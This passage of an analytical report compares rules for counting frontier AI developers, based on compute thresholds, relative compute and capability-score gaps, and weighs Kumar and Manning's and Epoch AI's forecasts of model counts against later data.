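At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Google had models above 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection had one exactly at that threshold. Eight more developers passed it in 2024: Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu and Saudi Aramco. Huawei followed in April 2025 and Alibaba in September, though the estimate for Alibaba is speculative. DeepSeek could be the fourteenth, since its V4-Pro is 3 percent below the threshold.

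The leader's growth doesn't affect this row. The count rises when followers train larger models or new companies arrive, and both happened in 2024. Anthropic and Meta had already trained large models and scaled up, while xAI and Mistral had only started in 2023.

The count in this row cannot fall because the definition has no recency window. A 24-month window would reduce the September 2026 count to about seven by removing Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zhipu, Inflection and Saudi Aramco. Some of those six may have trained newer models that are above the threshold but that nobody has estimated.

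With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, xAI and OpenAI qualify at the end of 2025, and Anthropic does too if we accept the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Google could be a fourth, but its 2025 models have no estimates. By September 2026, the newest models of nearly every leading company lack estimates, so we can safely say only that at least two developers had passed the threshold.

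### Growth by the leader and by the followers

For the other four rules, the cutoff moves, so the count can change because the developers' models change or because the cutoff does. To separate these effects, the table below first updates the models while keeping the old cutoff, then applies the new one.

| Rule and period | Starting count | New models, old cutoff | New models, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
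| One order of magnitude, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 12 | 13 | 2–4 |
| 10 points, end of 2025 to September 2026 | 6–7+ | 11 | 2–4 |
| 12 months, end of 2025 to September 2026 | 8+ | 11 | 9–10 |
| 6 months, end of 2025 to September 2026 | 3–4 | 10–11 | 4–6 |

The followers' own progress would have raised the count under every rule, but the rules differ in how much of that gain the moving cutoff offset.

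The relative compute count rose from three to twelve in 2024 because the largest known run stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP all year while nine more developers passed a tenth of it. These were Alibaba and the eight developers that also passed 10^25 FLOP. In 2025, xAI raised the largest known run tenfold, to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which raised the cutoff to 5 × 10^25. OpenAI passed the new cutoff, Anthropic probably did, and Google's older Gemini 1.0 Ultra was exactly at it. The other eight developers fell below it. Huawei was also below it, though it would have been counted under the old cutoff.

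The leader's growth since then is not public. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it also estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of that spending goes to serving customers and to experiments, so it doesn't measure training compute. If the companies' largest runs did grow at those rates from a similar starting point, Anthropic's would take about eight years to become ten times the size of OpenAI's. A relative rule would therefore probably count both as frontier developers for a long time, whatever happened to the smaller developers.

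On the capability index, the leading score rose by about 12 points between the end of 2025 and 3 September 2026. Anthropic gained about 13 points, Moonshot and Alibaba 11 each, xAI and DeepSeek 9, Z.ai 8 and Google only 4. These gains are approximate because they compare two editions of the index. Google went from clearly within 10 points of the leader to near that cutoff because it improved more slowly. Moonshot also ended near the cutoff, but it started further back than Google and improved almost as fast as the leader.

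Epoch AI finds that models not trained to reason have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, while the leading models have improved by 14. At those rates, a developer that started level with the leader and released only non-reasoning models would have fallen more than 10 points behind in about 15 months.

The score-gap row also depends on the day chosen. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically leads for about seven weeks. The last column uses the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. One day earlier, the 10-point count would have been eight or nine instead of two to four.

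The 12-month cutoff rose by only about 7 points over the same eight months, from o1's score to GPT-5's, because it lags the leader's score by a year. Most followers gained more than that. Meta rejoined the count with its Muse Spark models after a weak 2025, Thinking Machines qualified by a fraction of a point, and no developer known to have qualified at the end of 2025 dropped out. If the leaders' faster progress in 2026 sets the cutoffs in 2027, followers will have to improve faster to keep qualifying.

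The date given to a single model can matter just as much. Dating o3 by its announcement instead of its release would raise the 12-month cutoff for the end of 2025 from about 142.7 to 147.1 and reduce the count from eight developers to four, with xAI exactly at the cutoff.

At the end of 2023, the six-month count was one, because no other developer had matched GPT-4. That date has no 12-month figure because Globaia's chart of the index, which uses Epoch's data, starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 now scores 122 on that chart, about four points lower than in the edition used here, so the chart's current scores cannot be mixed with those used for the table.

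### Which developers depend on the rule

The end of 2025 is the latest date at which all six rules give a number. The table shows every developer that met at least one score-based rule.

| Developer | 10^25 | 10^26 | One order of magnitude | 10 points | 12 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
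| Anthropic | Yes | Speculative | Speculative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unknown | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Speculative | No | No | Borderline | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Only OpenAI clearly passes every rule. Anthropic and Google pass all three score-based rules, but their results under the compute rules are doubtful because of missing or speculative estimates rather than evidence of small training runs. xAI, by contrast, had the largest known run but only just missed, or only just met, the six-month limit.

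Anthropic's place under that limit looks more secure in a later edition of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in the data used here, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports a score of 152 and ranks it second among all models at its release.

The choice of rule matters most for whether Chinese developers are counted. DeepSeek and Moonshot qualify as frontier developers under a score rule but not under a compute rule. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A 12-month limit will therefore usually include at least one Chinese developer, while a six-month limit usually will not. In September 2026, unusually, Moonshot was within six months of the frontier, but only for a couple of days after Astra's release.

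Seven more developers appear at the end of 2025 only because of the 10^25 threshold: Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection and Saudi Aramco. They make up more than half of that row's upper figure.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast model counts

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published the most detailed forecast of how fixed and relative thresholds diverge. They project how much compute the world will use for training, then divide it among models of different sizes.

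Kumar and Manning start with total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of Romeo Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in Epoch's database from 2017 to 2023. Dean's detailed forecast is based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips in use. Kumar and Manning give it three times the weight of the Epoch figure and acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

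They then assume that training released models takes 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.

To divide the training compute among models, they use a pattern in the historical data. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest model that year, then:

share of training compute spent on models of size m or smaller = m^k

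The exponent k has been between about 0.9 and 1.1. At k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest account for 90 percent of the compute.

The last input is the share of all training compute that goes to the largest model. It has ranged from 15 percent in 2022 to 46 percent in 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest. Kumar and Manning draw this share at random from between 5 and 50 percent, favouring lower values for 2025 to 2028 because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale. The simulation then adds models of random sizes to each size band until it has used up that band's compute. They run it 1,000 times and report the median and a 90 percent interval.

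### The test on past years

Kumar and Manning check the method on 2020 through 2023 by comparing its results with the models in Epoch's database. In 2023, four models were above 10^25 FLOP, and the method's median was also four, with an interval of zero to five. There were 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the method's median was 22, with an interval of 13 to 44.

The relative counts fit less closely. The table shows models within one order of magnitude of the largest run:

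| Year | Observed | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5–24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5–34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4–28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5–35 |

All 24 of their comparisons fall inside the intervals. They consider this strong evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they chose the method's settings using data from the same years, so the comparisons don't test it on new data. Four comparisons are also trivial because the observed and predicted counts are both zero. About two of the other 20 would be expected to fall outside 90 percent intervals. None do, which suggests that the intervals are wide, although the comparisons are not independent.

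### Why one forecast rises and the other stays flat

These are the median forecasts:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 by year-end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Added during the year | | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Total above 10^26 by year-end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Released that year within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

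The first row is a running total and the last counts only the year's new models, so the second row gives the yearly increase in the first. It still more than doubles, from 22 to 48, so the divergence is real within the forecast. (The difference between two medians is not exactly the median of the yearly increase, but it is close enough for this purpose.)

The flat relative count follows almost entirely from the assumptions. Suppose total training compute is T and the largest model takes a share s of it. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest share 0.9T, and a typical one is about 0.32 times the size of the largest. Their number is then roughly:

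0.9T / (0.32 × s × T) ≈ 2.8 / s

T cancels out, so the number of models depends only on the largest model's share, not on the amount of compute in the world. Kumar and Manning use the same distribution for that share in every year from 2025 to 2028. The formula gives 56 models at a share of 5 percent and about six at 50 percent. The middle of their distribution is about 16 percent, which gives 18 models, close to their 14 to 16.

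The same formula explains the drop from 31 models in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For 2024, the forecast sets the largest model at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10 percent of the year's training compute, and the formula gives 28 models. For 2025, it assumes the largest model takes a larger, typical share, which lowers the count. The drop happens to resemble xAI's effect on the developer count in 2025, but the forecast did not predict Grok-3.

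The 90 percent interval for the relative count in 2028 is 7 to 35, which describes the forecast better than "stable" does. If one developer took half of all training compute, the count would fall to about six even if no other developer used less compute.

The forecast for 10^25 depends on more of the inputs. Its median for the end of 2028 is 165 models, with an interval of 103 to 306. Giving the largest model's share an even distribution lowers the median to 137, and weighting the two growth rates equally raises it to 195. Giving much more of the compute to smaller models raises it to 359, which is outside the original interval. Kumar and Manning include that last variant because Epoch's database misses many smaller models, and a 10^25 training run will be small by 2028.

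### Epoch's projection to 2030

A month later, Epoch AI projected the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by a different route. It starts from the largest training run, which it derives from investment in hardware, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then projects the total number of notable models per year and spreads them over smaller sizes according to the historical pattern. Its three scenarios differ in three inputs:

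| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models per year by 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Epoch lowered the investment figures in the median and aggressive scenarios after working out how much electricity all the training runs would need. Even so, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, which Epoch considers plausible but unlikely.

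The number counted above 10^26 FLOP at first depends heavily on how many models are near the largest run. By 2030, that threshold will be far below the frontier in all three scenarios, and the total number of models will matter much more. A count above a fixed threshold therefore gradually becomes a measure of the whole industry's size rather than of the frontier.

Both studies project growth in the absolute count, but at different speeds. Epoch's median reaches 80 models by the start of 2028, while Kumar and Manning's reaches 47 at about the same time and 81 a year later. The studies disagree more about the relative count. Epoch's median grows 11 percent a year to reach 11 models in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025, while Kumar and Manning's median for 2025 is 14. The gap illustrates that "within one order of magnitude" gives a stable number only if one knows how concentrated training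 compute is, which neither study could know in advance.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Its two-year projections of the number of new models were off by an average of five, and its five-year projections by an average of 8.5.

### The forecasts against later data

The evidence so far fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They expected 45 models above it by the end of 2025, with an interval of 32 to 64. Epoch AI had already listed 33 by the middle of that year, or 32 without the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth.

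The known number of models above 10^26 FLOP is lower than the median forecast in either study. By the end of 2025, four released models had estimates above the threshold: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning's median was seven, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch's was about ten. Several candidates have no estimate, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If three of them passed the threshold, the total would match Kumar and Manning's median. But a leading model can fall below the threshold, as GPT-5's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP shows.

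The relative forecast has the same problem. Six models released in 2025 have training compute estimates within one order of magnitude of the largest training run at the time: Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This count is just below the forecast interval of 7 to 25, and adding one Gemini model that lacks an estimate would bring it into that range.

Kumar and Manning expect two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of zero to five. There is little evidence to check this forecast against. In November, Globaia still listed the first publicly announced run of that size as something to watch for. A count of zero would fall within the interval, and press reports about GPT-6 Astra leave open the possibility that a run of that size has already taken place.

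The shortfall at 10^26 could be due to fewer very large runs or greater secrecy, and the public data are not enough to tell which. It is too early to call the forecast a failure at 10^26 or a success at 10^25, because most of it covers years still to come.

### From models to developers

Neither forecast can be turned into a number of developers by dividing by a typical number of models each. Epoch's mid-2025 list shows why, once its models are sorted by year:

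| Period | New models above 10^25 | New developers | Total models | Total developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 8 | 21 | 11 |
| First half of 2025 | 12 | 1 | 33 | 12 |

In 2024, roughly half of new models added a developer to the count. In the first half of 2025, only one in twelve did, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers already counted made almost all the rest. The average number of models per developer rose from 1.3 to 2.75 and would probably have kept rising.

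If there are 165 models in 2028, as forecast, there would be 60 developers at 2.75 models per developer, but 23 if only one new model in twelve came from a new developer. Neither figure is a forecast, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the number of developers would be even if the number of models were known.

Converting model counts to developer counts is even less reliable for models trained with the most compute. The six 2025 models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run came from three developers, with two each from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecast of 15 such models a year could mean 15 developers releasing one each or three releasing five each.

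Counting the developers that a law covers requires further adjustments. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models offered only outside the EU or the United States, and video models that the EU's rules may not cover. The totals also leave out companies that modify someone else's model and could become responsible for the result.

Training costs give some idea of which conversion is more plausible at each threshold. Under the assumptions that gave $139 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, and it will cost about $7 million two years later if computing keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate. Dozens of companies could afford that, so a total of 60 developers above 10^25 is conceivable. But in Epoch's median scenario, the largest runs will need a $200 billion cluster by 2030, and very few organizations could pay for one, however many models they trained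 with it.
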